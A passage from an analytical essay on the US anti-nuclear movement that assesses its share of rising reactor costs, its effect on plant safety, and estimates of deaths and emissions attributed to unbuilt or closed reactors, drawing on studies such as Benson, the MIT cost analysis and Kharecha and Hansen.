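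In his account, rules that changed during construction did the worst damage. Sometimes the NRC required new equipment inside walls that were already standing, and workers had to chip out concrete. When two pipes got in each other's way, a supervisor could once have moved one a few inches. Later, engineers at the head office had to recalculate how the pipes would behave in an earthquake while the welders waited for hours. Some builders added features in anticipation of rules that never came.

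He did not think new knowledge justified the tightening. The lessons of Three Mile Island had added only a few percent to costs, and research in the late 1970s had shown that emergency cooling worked better than critics feared. He concluded that the tightening was "a strictly political phenomenon."

### How much of the cost rise was regulation

Cohen was right that costs rose and that regulation was partly responsible, but his fourfold figure is too high.

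Manufacturers sold some of his early plants, including Dresden, on fixed-price "turnkey" contracts, so their prices understate what they cost to build. Manufacturers offered these contracts until about 1966, and Linda Cohen cites estimates that they lost as much as $1 billion on them. Correcting for this makes only a small difference, because Duke's cost per kilowatt rose more than ninefold even though its early plants were not turnkey.

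He also blamed regulation for some cost increases that came from inflation. The doubling he attributes to longer schedules depends on the high inflation and interest rates of the late 1970s. His own figures for plants begun when inflation was 4 percent suggest that stretching a project from seven years to twelve would have raised its cost by roughly half. Regulators did not cause all of the delay, since Ehrlich found that utilities slowed their own projects when they ran short of customers or money.

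The biggest problem is in data that Cohen himself presents. United Engineers, a construction firm, estimated costs for the Department of Energy for both the typical nuclear plant and a small group of the cheapest. Both groups bought the same materials at the same prices, but in 1987 labor cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the typical plant, $660 at the cheapest nuclear plants and $520 at a coal plant. From 1976 to 1988, costs rose by 13.6 percent a year for the typical nuclear plant, 8.4 percent for the cheapest group and 7.7 percent for a coal plant, which multiplied them by about 4.6, 2.6 and 2.4.

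The best builders faced the same regulator and kept their cost growth close to that of coal. Cohen knew this, and explained that some companies stayed in close contact with the NRC and saw new rules coming, while others were overwhelmed. That is plausible, but then a large part of the increase came from companies that handled changing rules badly, and he assigned all of it to the rules. (The comparison flatters the best group a little, because the cheapest plants will include some that were just lucky.)

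*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), an MIT study, used the same Department of Energy estimates. It first examined the construction costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. A popular explanation is that utilities kept changing designs, so the study also examined four standard designs separately. Costs rose within each of them, and for three of the four the first plant built was the cheapest.

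A breakdown of one common reactor design's cost into 61 items shows that indirect costs caused 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs include head-office engineering, on-site supervision and temporary buildings, but not the concrete, equipment and labor that go directly into the plant. The estimators who kept the cost database blamed new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, rework, late design changes, inspections and low morale.

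To explain the increases, the MIT group built a detailed model of one part, the containment building. Its design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but workers installed about 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Productivity across the construction industry fell by about 14 percent in the years they studied, but it fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980, after Three Mile Island. In interviews at nuclear sites, workers said they could not get anything useful done for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. They blamed 27 percent of the lost time on missing materials and tools, a problem that has little to do with safety rules.

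Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly 30 percent of the containment's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to direct interference from safety inspectors and quality checks. People often misquote this as regulation's share of nuclear cost growth. The containment accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and most of its increase came after 1987, long after utilities stopped ordering reactors. The figure also leaves out safety rules that raised costs indirectly, by changing the design or slowing workers in other ways. For the whole plant in the 1970s and 1980s, the share could well be higher than 30 percent, but the study doesn't show how much higher.

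Construction costs also rose outside the United States. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they climbed into the 1980s in most countries with data and then leveled off, with South Korea the main exception. American intervenors can't have caused the increases abroad. However, Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* concludes from a comparison of seven countries that American cost growth was largely the result of stricter regulation after 1979. That regulation may explain the cost growth of plants finished in the 1980s, but it can't explain why utilities stopped ordering in 1975.

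### What licensing delay cost

Linda Cohen's results allow a rough estimate of what intervenors cost utilities by delaying construction permits. Cases in which they raised the issue of accidents took 11.2 months longer than others. She uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that each month of delay cost about one-third of 1 percent of the construction cost, counting interest and replacement electricity. Studies that tried to include more costs put the figure at over two-thirds of 1 percent.

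At the lower rate, the delay adds 11.2 × ⅓ ≈ 3.7 percent to the cost of the plant, and at the higher rate it adds 11.2 × ⅔ ≈ 7.5 percent. The likely length of the delay ranges from about 4 to 18 months, so the added cost could be anything from 1.4 to 12 percent. The CBO's summary gives a larger monthly cost, $8.9 million instead of $3.6 million, which appears to include inflation and would put the added cost at about 9 percent. Linda Cohen also mentions a RAND Corporation study that found, contrary to all these estimates, that permit time was probably not a significant determinant of cost.

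Plants begun after 1970 overran their budgets by 241 percent on average, according to a survey that the MIT group cites. Delay that added 4 to 7.5 percent to the cost of a plant would explain at most about 3 percent of an overrun that size. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the overrun excludes interest and the delay cost is largely interest, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

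The sum leaves out several ways in which opposition could have raised costs. The most important is backfits, changes made to a plant during construction to meet new rules. A permit delay adds interest on a plant that is mostly unbuilt, while a new rule halfway through construction can require tearing out finished work. Any such rule that intervenors helped bring about would have applied to every plant in the country, including those nobody had contested. Formal backfit orders were rare before 1979, and Linda Cohen reports that the one for fire protection cost only about $1 million a plant. But builders also redesigned plants in anticipation of new rules.

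The sum also covers only the construction permit. Delaying a finished plant was far more expensive, at more than a million dollars a day by Bernard Cohen's estimate. He estimates that the dispute over Seabrook's emergency plan took about three years and added a billion dollars, or roughly a sixth of the plant's final cost. He also reports, citing the utility's own history of the plant, that intervenors held up Shoreham's construction permit for three years with a hearing that they turned into "a circus". Even if that account is accurate, three years at the rates above would add 12 to 24 percent, which is substantial but far less than the cost growth of plants in the 1980s.

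### Protest, local politics and the fate of projects

Other researchers have looked for the movement's influence by comparing places. Berndt and Aldrich (2014), in *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?*, studied more than 200 projects that utilities announced between 1954 and 1996, barely half of which ever sold power. Aldrich and Berndt's *Replication Data* (2016) covers 228 host communities and includes each county's population and politics, the reactor and the regulations. Regulation, the reactor's characteristics and collective action (people organizing together) best predicted whether a project succeeded.

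This is decent evidence that organized communities made a difference to individual projects. It is weaker evidence about the halt as a whole, because the study starts with announced projects and utilities ordered no reactors after 1978. Piazza and Perretti (2020), in *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism*, found that protest increased after a utility canceled a reactor, apparently because the victory encouraged activists to continue. Counting protests near canceled plants will therefore overestimate how many plants the protests stopped.

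Protest may also have discouraged orders through state regulators, who decide how much profit a utility may earn on its investments. In *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain* (2022), Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza link protests near nuclear plants to lower returns for the companies that owned them. They argue that protest makes regulators look harder at a company, even on matters the protesters never raised. Lower returns make it harder for a utility to borrow for any large project. Since most of the protests came after 1976, this could help explain why utilities gave up on half-built reactors and did not order new ones in the 1980s, but it can't explain the collapse in orders in 1975.

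The best evidence on costs from political scientists and economists is about state politics. In *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, Benson (2019) compared 111 nuclear and 116 coal plants, most of which began construction in the 1960s and 1970s. After allowing for income, wage laws, the date, and the size and type of the plant, he found that nuclear plants cost about 21 percent more in states whose policies were one standard deviation more liberal, with a likely range of roughly 7 to 36 percent. They also took about 8 percent longer to build. Coal plants showed no clear difference in cost or construction time.

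The coal comparison makes it less likely that liberal states were simply expensive places to build. But Benson had no direct measure of opposition to any plant, and his coal plants were all finished by 1978, while many of the nuclear plants were finished in the harder decade that followed. The number of registered environmental groups in a state had no detectable effect on nuclear costs. This suggests that the general political climate mattered more than the number of organizations, although a count of groups is a poor measure of how hard they worked.

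### The movement's share

The Cato Institute's 1983 article *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* drew on a survey mailed in October 1980. It found that most regulators, congressional leaders, outside experts and financiers supported nuclear power, and inferred that "a relatively few dissenters" had played a major role in blocking it. Utility executives also supported nuclear power, but they were not willing to pay for new reactors and had not ordered one in almost two years at the time of the survey.

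The evidence suggests that the anti-nuclear movement did very little to cause the collapse of reactor orders in 1974 and 1975. Protesters had not yet begun occupying sites, intervenors had not deterred buyers in the previous two years, and the sudden drop fits the change in demand and the shortage of capital. Utilities would very probably have stopped ordering around then even without organized opposition.

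The movement is more likely to have caused some of the 71 cancellations after 1978 and contributed to the lack of new orders in the 1980s. It directly raised costs by a few percent at most plants, by slowing permits, and by much more at a handful such as Seabrook. Its indirect effect on costs, through regulators, was probably bigger, but nobody has measured it. That effect must be smaller than the total effect of regulation, because the NRC was also responding to its own staff's doubts, the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island. The total was well short of the fourfold increase Bernard Cohen calculated.

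These causes also made each other worse, so no one can say exactly what share of the halt each one explains. A new rule that added a year to construction cost far more at 15 percent interest than it would have at 5, and a utility with growing sales could have absorbed the expense. Without the movement, utilities would probably have finished some of the reactors they abandoned after 1978, especially those well under construction, but the hundreds that the AEC's planners expected would still not have been built.

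## Whether opposition made plants safer

Stricter regulation made reactors more expensive, so it matters whether it also made them safer. Opposition could have made plants safer in several ways. Intervenors helped bring about general rules, such as the 1973 emergency cooling rule, and helped discredit the AEC, whose successor had no duty to promote reactors. The regulators' staff took up problems that intervenors had raised, sometimes after a licensing board had rejected the objection. And a utility that expected hostile lawyers to examine its paperwork had a reason to be careful with the paperwork, and perhaps with the plant itself.

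Most of the effect of opposition on safety is very hard to measure, because a new rule or agency covers every American reactor at once and leaves none for comparison. But regulators examined some plants for much longer than others, so researchers can check whether those plants ran better afterward.

### Benson's comparison of 115 reactors

Linda Cohen had traced most licensing delay to the staff's own safety concerns, so she warned in 1979 that faster licensing might make plants less safe. She had almost no operating records to test this, but Andrew Benson had 37 years of them when he wrote in 2022.

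Utilities have to send the NRC a report when, for example, a safety system fails, a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, or a plant breaks the operating limits in its license. The NRC made the reporting criteria uniform on January 1, 1984, so Benson started his count then. He counted the monthly reports for 115 reactors through 2020, which gave him 45,235 reactor-months of data. Just over half of those reactor-months had no reports.

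He compared reactors within the same year, so the industry's general improvement over time can't explain his result. He also allowed for each reactor's age and size, the experience of the firms that designed and built it, the type of owner, the politics of the state while the plant was running, and the number of reports from similar reactors and from others at the same site.

Operators filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports for reactors whose operating-license review took 1 percent longer. The figure stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 percent when Benson varied the controls, for instance by adding construction cost and building time or by comparing only reactors of closely related design. None of these results is likely to be due to chance. Operating-license reviews averaged 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it, nearly four times as long. By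 Benson's formula, an increase of that size corresponds to 42 percent fewer reports (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58).

Benson also found no sign that newer reactors did better, which is hard to reconcile with the 42 percent. If longer reviews had made plants that much safer, the later reactors should have had far fewer reports than the older ones. Perhaps something else about the later plants, such as their size, canceled the gain. Long reviews and few incidents may also have a common cause.

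Benson warns that his method does not establish cause. He looked for something like a natural experiment and found nothing usable. The review overlapped with construction, so a utility that built slowly also had a long review. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the owner suspended construction after applying for its operating licenses, and the very long wait that followed probably had little to do with opponents. Bias could also hide a real benefit, because a careless builder might attract a longer review and still have more incidents later.

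The evidence that opponents themselves made plants safer is weaker still. Benson measured state governments' participation by the documents they filed. A typical difference in filings between cases went with a 9 percent longer review, and with one about 31 percent longer among applications from 1975 onward. But a state's filings had no direct relation to the number of incidents once the plant was running.

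That absence doesn't prove much. Together, his two results imply that a review 9 percent longer should go with only about 3 percent fewer reports, a difference probably too small to detect in his data. Benson doubts that the states did much for safety. He thinks they objected mainly to a plant's location, as at Shoreham, and that their complaints about its design followed from that. He also had no measure of what private groups such as Mothers for Peace did, though they raised many of the technical objections.

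The length of the construction permit review had no relation to later incidents either, although intervenors had put a great deal of work into that stage. Benson suggests that the design was too unfinished then for scrutiny of one plant to matter much. He adds that the biggest design improvements, like the emergency cooling rule, applied to all plants, so his comparison between plants can't detect their effect. Those improvements may have been the movement's largest contribution.

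### What small incidents leave out

Few of the incidents in Benson's data were serious. The NRC screens the reports to separate minor problems, such as a missed test, from events that could have melted a core. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how the staff calculate the chance that an event would have ended in core damage. Roughly speaking, they call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

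Most reports fall far below the threshold for a precursor. According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), utilities issued 165 reports in 2024, and the staff set aside 141 at the first screening. Nine turned out to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no utility had reported.

Risk is very uneven even among precursors. Two of the 74 that the NRC identified from 2015 through 2024 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. A plant could halve its reports and be hardly any safer if the events it eliminated were harmless. Utilities also write the reports themselves, so a low count could partly reflect a reluctance to file.

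Small faults sometimes matter. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a warning of the accident at Three Mile Island, but a simple count of faults gives it the same weight as a late inspection.

### After Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to changes that mostly concerned the people running the plants. The NRC made utilities improve operator training, review control room layouts, and install instruments showing whether a relief valve was actually open, which the operators there had not had. Today at least two resident inspectors work at each site, plants must notify the NRC of serious events immediately, and the agency's operations center is staffed around the clock, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022).

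In 1979 the utilities' chief executives set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which describes its work in a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Teams of experts evaluate each plant about every two years. They watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies and tell the company's chief executive what they found, sometimes with an overall grade from 1 to 5. A board attached to the institute accredits each plant's training programs, renews the accreditation every six years, and can put a poor program on probation. The institute also collects reports of mishaps and shares the lessons across the industry, which no comparable body did at the time of the 1977 mishap at Davis-Besse.

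Opponents can take part in a licensing hearing, but the institute decides who receives its evaluations. Utilities can be frank with inspectors from other companies because opponents are not present, but outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

The accident did more than the movement to bring about these reforms. Intervenors had said little about training, and public pressure had not made the industry share its warnings. The industry set up its new institute within months of the accident.

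The movement still had some influence on the reforms that followed the accident. Opponents' attacks on the AEC had helped create the NRC, which began its resident inspector program in the late 1970s, before the accident. If the AEC had still been promoting reactors in 1979, it might have settled for weaker reforms. Congress and the utilities also knew that a large part of the public was ready to believe the worst. Nobody can say how much weaker the reforms would have been without the movement.

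The nuclear industry's account of how plants became safer leaves out its opponents. In *40 Years After Three Mile Island, Nuclear Plants Are Among the Safest*, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, calls the accident a turning point. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO, and a regulatory focus on the largest risks for the improvement.

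### The long-run record

American plants have far fewer mishaps than they did around 1980. The figures for significant events come from the NRC's *Trends in Nuclear Plant Performance*, those for shutdowns from NEI, and those for event reports from Benson. The NRC's early ratings come from NEI, and its 2025 ratings come from the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

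| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant events per reactor in a year | Almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) |
| Median automatic shutdowns per reactor in a year | 7.3 (1980) | 0 (2000) |
| Event reports per reactor | About 5 a month (mid-1980s) | About 1 every three months (since 2001) |
| Reactors in the NRC's top rating | About 75% (2000) | 95% (2025) |

The ratings have not risen steadily. Every reactor was in the top category at the end of 2019, compared with 85 of 94 for 2024 and 90 of 95 for 2025. A reactor can drop out of the top category over a fairly minor problem. Two of the five reactors outside it for 2025 were at Watts Bar, where the owner had failed to maintain the public address system.

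More serious events are now rare. The NRC (2026) found that no event at a commercial plant in fiscal 2025 qualified as an "abnormal occurrence", its term for an event that matters to public health or safety. The 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the NRC began counting them. But Hunter also reports 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators from 2022 through 2024, which ties the record for a three-year period.

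Core damage happens too rarely to measure its frequency directly, so the NRC estimates it with models of each plant. Using the NRC's models and data, NEI reports that better equipment and fewer disturbances cut the risk at a range of representative plants by a factor of three to seven. Mark Thaggard, head of the NRC's risk analysis division, also reports in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* that the average risk fell by a large amount. His figure covers only accidents that start inside the plant, and he cautions that earthquakes and other outside hazards can add significantly to the risk. Of the 51 measures his division examined, 32 showed no clear trend.

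Thaggard dates the largest gains to 1988 through 2000, with smaller ones since. By 1988 the mass protests were mostly over, and almost every plant that would ever run had its license. Benson's data also point to better operation rather than better design, because the typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than it had in 1984.

Owners had their own reasons to improve safety, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. This matters most to a company that can't pass its costs on to captive customers. Reactors that utilities had transferred to such companies had about a sixth fewer reports than others.

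One of Benson's results suggests that outside scrutiny kept working after the hearings ended. Reactors in states with more liberal policies had 7 to 8 percent fewer reports for each standard deviation of difference in policy, although states have no authority over reactor safety. Benson mentions Diablo Canyon's independent safety committee as an example of how state politics might affect a plant. The committee can't order PG&E to do anything, but it holds public meetings and asks questions. The same pressure might also change what a company chooses to report, and it isn't possible to tell from the data whether plants became safer or companies reported less.

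### Testing the rules one at a time

The industry's main objection is that many requirements added cost without measurable benefit. NEI also argues that trivial items take attention away from important ones, which would make some rules harmful. Expensive rules would also have done indirect harm if they discouraged new plants and so kept older ones running longer.

The station blackout rule of 1988 withstands this objection well. In a station blackout, a plant loses grid power and its diesel generators fail, which leaves most of the cooling pumps without electricity. The rule required each utility to show that its plant could keep the core cool for a set number of hours during a blackout.

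Thaggard names this rule as one possible reason plants became safer. Later experience shows that it dealt with a real danger. The two precursors that made up most of the risk between 2015 and 2024 both began with a loss of grid power, and diesel generators were among the equipment that failed most often. This evidence doesn't show how much the rule achieved, because utilities were making other changes in the same years.

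Opponents can claim a little of the credit. Station blackout was on the NRC's list of unresolved safety issues, and Linda Cohen notes that intervenors rallied around these issues for a while. Congress requires the agency to keep a program for such issues, and members of the public can still propose new ones.

The fire rules are a more mixed case. The first round was cheap and responded to the Browns Ferry fire, which was nearly a much worse accident. The NRC later added detailed requirements that applied regardless of how much a room or cable mattered to safety. It then let utilities replace these requirements with a program based on the fire risks at their own plant, and approved the first such program in 2010. According to the NRC, 43 running reactors have switched.

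The industry has a point, since the regulator would hardly have offered this choice if it had thought the detailed rules were the best use of effort at every plant. But more than half of American reactors still operate under the older rules. That may be because switching takes a great deal of analysis, but their owners evidently found the old requirements tolerable.

The emergency cooling rule was the intervenors' greatest technical success, but it also fits the industry's complaint best. It was expensive for older plants, and the large pipe break it mainly dealt with has never happened at a commercial reactor. That doesn't show whether the rule was worth the money, because the accident was always expected to be very rare.

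## The deaths and emissions attributed to plants that were not built

Critics of the movement weigh any gain in reactor safety against the harm from the coal and gas that utilities burned instead. Smoke from coal plants shortens lives even in normal operation, while reactors produce almost none. American utilities canceled nearly half of the reactors they ordered and placed no new orders for decades after 1978, so they kept burning coal in plants that reactors could have replaced. The reactors that opened have killed very few people in the United States. Critics conclude that opponents protected the public from a small danger but left it exposed to a much larger one, and that the extra carbon dioxide made climate change worse.

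The economist Alex Tabarrok attributed deaths to unbuilt nuclear plants in *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), though he blamed the Chernobyl accident for ending reactor construction in the United States. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written for the AI research group AI Impacts, puts the American loss at "thousands or tens of thousands of premature deaths per year". Heninger blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules and is unsure whether activists used them deliberately to stop reactors.

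### Deaths per terawatt-hour

The usual measure is deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour supplies about 150,000 people in the European Union for a year. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, calculates that a town of that size would have at least 25 deaths a year if it ran entirely on coal, about three a year on gas, and one every 33 years on nuclear power.

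Kharecha and Hansen, climate scientists at a NASA institute, used similar rates in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013).

| Source | Deaths per TWh, Our World in Data | Deaths per TWh, Kharecha and Hansen (range) | Tons of CO2 per GWh, AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 28.7 (7.2–114) | 800 |
| Gas | 3 | 2.8 (0.7–11.2) | 500 |
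| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.074 | 3 |

The two sets of fossil fuel rates agree because they come from the same study, which Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson published in *The Lancet* in 2007. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relies on it. The study covers European power plants, and its range runs from a quarter of the central figure to four times that figure.

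Ritchie calculated the nuclear rate separately. She assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima, and divided the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors generated from 1965 to 2021. Most of those deaths came from the evacuation around Fukushima, not radiation.

She thinks the fossil fuel rates are far too low for the world. Multiplied by the world's output in 2021, they give 280,000 deaths, while newer research on air pollution implies 1.1 to 2.55 million, or 4 to 9 times as many. Two of her reasons matter less for the United States, namely that many countries have weaker pollution controls than Europe and that they build power plants closer to cities. Her third reason, that scientists now think polluted air does more harm than they thought in 2007, applies everywhere. The true American rate for coal is therefore probably above 25,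 but perhaps not 4 to 9 times as high.

### The sum for a fifth of American electricity

Three quantities determine the toll: how much nuclear electricity is missing, which fuel replaced it, and how much of the shortfall the movement caused.

*Deaths per year = missing terawatt-hours × (death rate of the replacement fuel − death rate of nuclear) × the movement's share*

Heninger imagined moving another fifth of American electricity from fossil fuels to nuclear power. He chose a fifth because shifts of about that size had already happened. Between 2010 and 2022 coal fell from 45 to 20 percent of generation and gas rose from 24 to 40. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so a fifth is about 800 terawatt-hours.

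- If reactors replace coal: 800 × (25 − 0.03) ≈ 20,000 deaths avoided a year.
- If reactors replace gas: 800 × (3 − 0.03) ≈ 2,400, which Heninger rounds to 2,000.
- The reactors themselves: 800 × 0.03 ≈ 20 deaths a year.

The same shift would avoid about 640 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if it replaced coal, or 400 million if it replaced gas. AI Impacts values these reductions at about $30 billion and $20 billion, using the U.S. government's estimate of $51 of damage per ton.

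Heninger's figures don't give the share attributable to the movement. The table applies three different shares to them, chosen only to show how much the result depends on that share.

| Fuel that reactors would have replaced | Movement caused all of the shortfall | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Half coal, half gas | 11,000 | 5,500 | 1,100 |
| Gas | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

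The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, before any doubt about the death rates themselves.

Coal is a better guess than gas for what an unbuilt reactor would have displaced in the 1980s. Kharecha and Hansen point out that gas plants efficient enough to run around the clock became available only in the early 1990s, and that coal plants were much closer to nuclear plants in size and use. A reactor that opened in 1985 would probably have displaced mostly coal for its first 25 years and increasingly gas after that. If so, the yearly toll from not building it was highest in the past and is much smaller now.

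Utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because demand slowed and borrowing became expensive, so high estimates of the movement's share are hard to defend. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time, as American plants now do, generates about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. It prevents about 200 deaths a year if it replaces coal, and about 23 if it replaces gas. If utilities had finished all 71 reactors they canceled after 1978, at that size and in place of coal, the reactors would have prevented about 14,000 deaths a year. If opposition was decisive for ten of them, those ten would have prevented about 2,000 deaths a year in place of coal, or 230 in place of gas. These estimates are somewhat high, because American reactors ran much less of the time in the 1980s.

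Even two thousand deaths a year would add up to 50,000 over 25 years, more than the Atomic Energy Commission's highest estimate of deaths from a single reactor accident.

### Reactors that ran and reactors that closed

Kharecha and Hansen asked what would have happened if the world's existing nuclear plants had never run. They assumed coal would have replaced every reactor that ran more than 65 percent of the time and gas the rest, a mix of about 95 percent coal. They multiplied each country's nuclear output from 1971 to 2009 by the difference in death rates between nuclear power and the fuels replacing it.

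Kharecha and Hansen concluded that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tons of carbon dioxide. They estimated that it prevented an average of 76,000 deaths a year from 2000 to 2009, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000. By the same method, nuclear power had caused about 4,900 deaths, including 1,500 in the United States. Most of these were cancer deaths calculated from small doses of radiation. They thought the figure was probably far too high, since a United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths by 2006 to radiation from Chernobyl.

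Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, and several colleagues criticized Kharecha and Hansen's estimate of the deaths and emissions that nuclear power had prevented. Kharecha and Hansen's *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) rejects two of the charges, that they had treated nuclear power as the only serious replacement for fossil fuels and that they had picked the worst estimates for coal. They were right on the second point, since they had used average rates and reported the ranges. Their assumption that coal would have supplied 95 percent of the replacement power does more to raise their total, but it is reasonable for most of the period. They also left out climate deaths and nonfatal illness, and including these would have made nuclear power look better.

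This result is good evidence that reactors save lives when they replace coal. It doesn't estimate the harm opponents caused by blocking plants, because all the plants studied were built.

Germany offers a more direct test, because its government closed working reactors after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used a machine learning model and hourly records from power plants to estimate how each plant would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. AI Impacts reports their estimate of about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the published version they put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of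 an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

A later analysis, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributed 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of emissions to the phase-out. That averages fewer than 500 deaths a year from 2011 to 2023, less than half the earlier estimate. Both studies found that people died because coal plants ran more.

Closing a finished reactor is a much clearer mistake than not building one, because the money to build it has already been spent. AI Impacts cites an estimate of $29 per megawatt-hour for running an existing American plant, against $129 to $198 for power from a new one. The German figures therefore apply best to Shoreham, the finished plant that New York closed, and much less well to the dozens of reactors that utilities abandoned early. The replacement fuel can also differ. A study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman found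 that when a large American nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas plants in the same state replaced the lost power.

Some of the old opponents also came to worry about the emissions from replacing nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Dilemma* (2018) warned that deep cuts in carbon emissions would be much harder to achieve if gas and coal replaced the country's remaining reactors.

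### Chernobyl and the missing reactors

The largest estimates concern the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986. Bad design and operators' mistakes caused the core to melt. Explosions then wrecked the reactor and its building, and a fire in the open core spread radioactive material for about nine days. Soviet officials waited 36 hours to tell local residents. About 70 percent of the fallout landed in Belarus, and more than 500,000 people worked on the emergency response and cleanup.

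In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared the growth in the number of running reactors in 34 countries before and after the Chernobyl accident. In their simplest estimate, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Nearly all of the decline was in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. Makarin, Qian and Wang suspected that fossil fuel companies had exploited the public's fear, and looked for evidence of this in Congress and the newspapers.

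One study matched campaign donations from 1979 to 2014 with votes on nuclear bills. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil fuel money were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power. Afterward they were more likely to, mainly on close votes. Fossil fuel companies also raised their donations by about 40 percent relative to other companies in the election cycle when the accident happened. The evidence on votes is fairly strong, though donors may have given to members who were already changing their minds. The evidence for the rise in donations is weaker, because the rise is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

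The newspaper analysis covered the three largest dailies in each state and used ChatGPT to sort articles about nuclear energy into positive, negative and neutral. Fossil fuel companies didn't buy more advertising after the accident. But at papers where the ratio of fossil fuel advertising to other large companies' advertising had been twice as high beforehand, negative articles increased by roughly a fifth more. Editors may have avoided offending advertisers, or papers in oil and coal regions may have had readers who already disliked nuclear power.

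The paper also argues that stopping new construction made the existing plants more dangerous. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to those elsewhere, and more of them had early designs. Makarin and colleagues used past accidents to estimate how risk varies with a reactor's age and design, and predicted that risk had risen sharply since the early 1990s. This prediction fits badly with the long fall in event reports in the United States, where better operation evidently outweighed age. It is still fair to say that newer designs would have been safer than the old plants that stayed open.

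The researchers estimated the years of life lost from satellite measurements of haze over the city nearest each nuclear plant from 2001 to 2020. Outside China, haze fell by about a fifth after a new plant began to run. They converted this drop into fine particles, then into life expectancy, and multiplied by the population nearby, which gave 816,058 years of life saved per plant. They estimated that Chernobyl prevented 389 plants (0.301 a year × 34 countries × 38 years), for a worldwide loss of 318 million years of life. For the United States, they extended the earlier growth trend and calculated that 173 missing plants had led to a loss of 141 million years.

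Chernobyl can't have prevented 173 American reactors. The growth before 1986 came from reactors that utilities had ordered by 1974, so it would have stopped even without the accident. By 2003 American utilities had canceled 124 reactors in all, many of them before Chernobyl.

The American number has two more problems. The calculation multiplies the number of missing reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. In 2017, the United States had 99 reactors at 60 plants. The benefit also comes entirely from foreign plants, because no new American plant site opened between 2001 and 2020. A single large reactor replacing coal at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour would save about 76,000 years of life over 38 years, assuming each death means ten lost years of life. That is less than a tenth of the paper's figure for a plant. Ritchie's higher death rates could close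 much of the gap, but they are global rates, not American ones.

Makarin and colleagues wrote that the estimates "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident, which they noted could bias the result in either direction. They also declined to say whether the world was worse off overall, because they could not estimate the cost of possible meltdowns at the additional reactors.

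### Whether utilities would have built them

Defenders of the movement reply that nuclear power would have been too expensive to compete anyway. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident only one of several factors, and the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Nuclear Energy Meets Climate Change* traces the recent decline in American nuclear capacity to two causes, both related to price.

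Whether cost also justifies the decision depends on the replacement fuel. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million. At that value, the deaths from coal cost about $250 per megawatt-hour, more than the price of power from a new reactor. For gas, the deaths cost about $30 and the carbon about $25, or $55 in total. New nuclear power costs roughly $100 more than gas at the middle of the ranges that AI Impacts cites, so replacing gas isn't worth it at those prices. A Cato Institute analysis similarly found that avoided carbon emissions do not make up for the current cost of building reactors.

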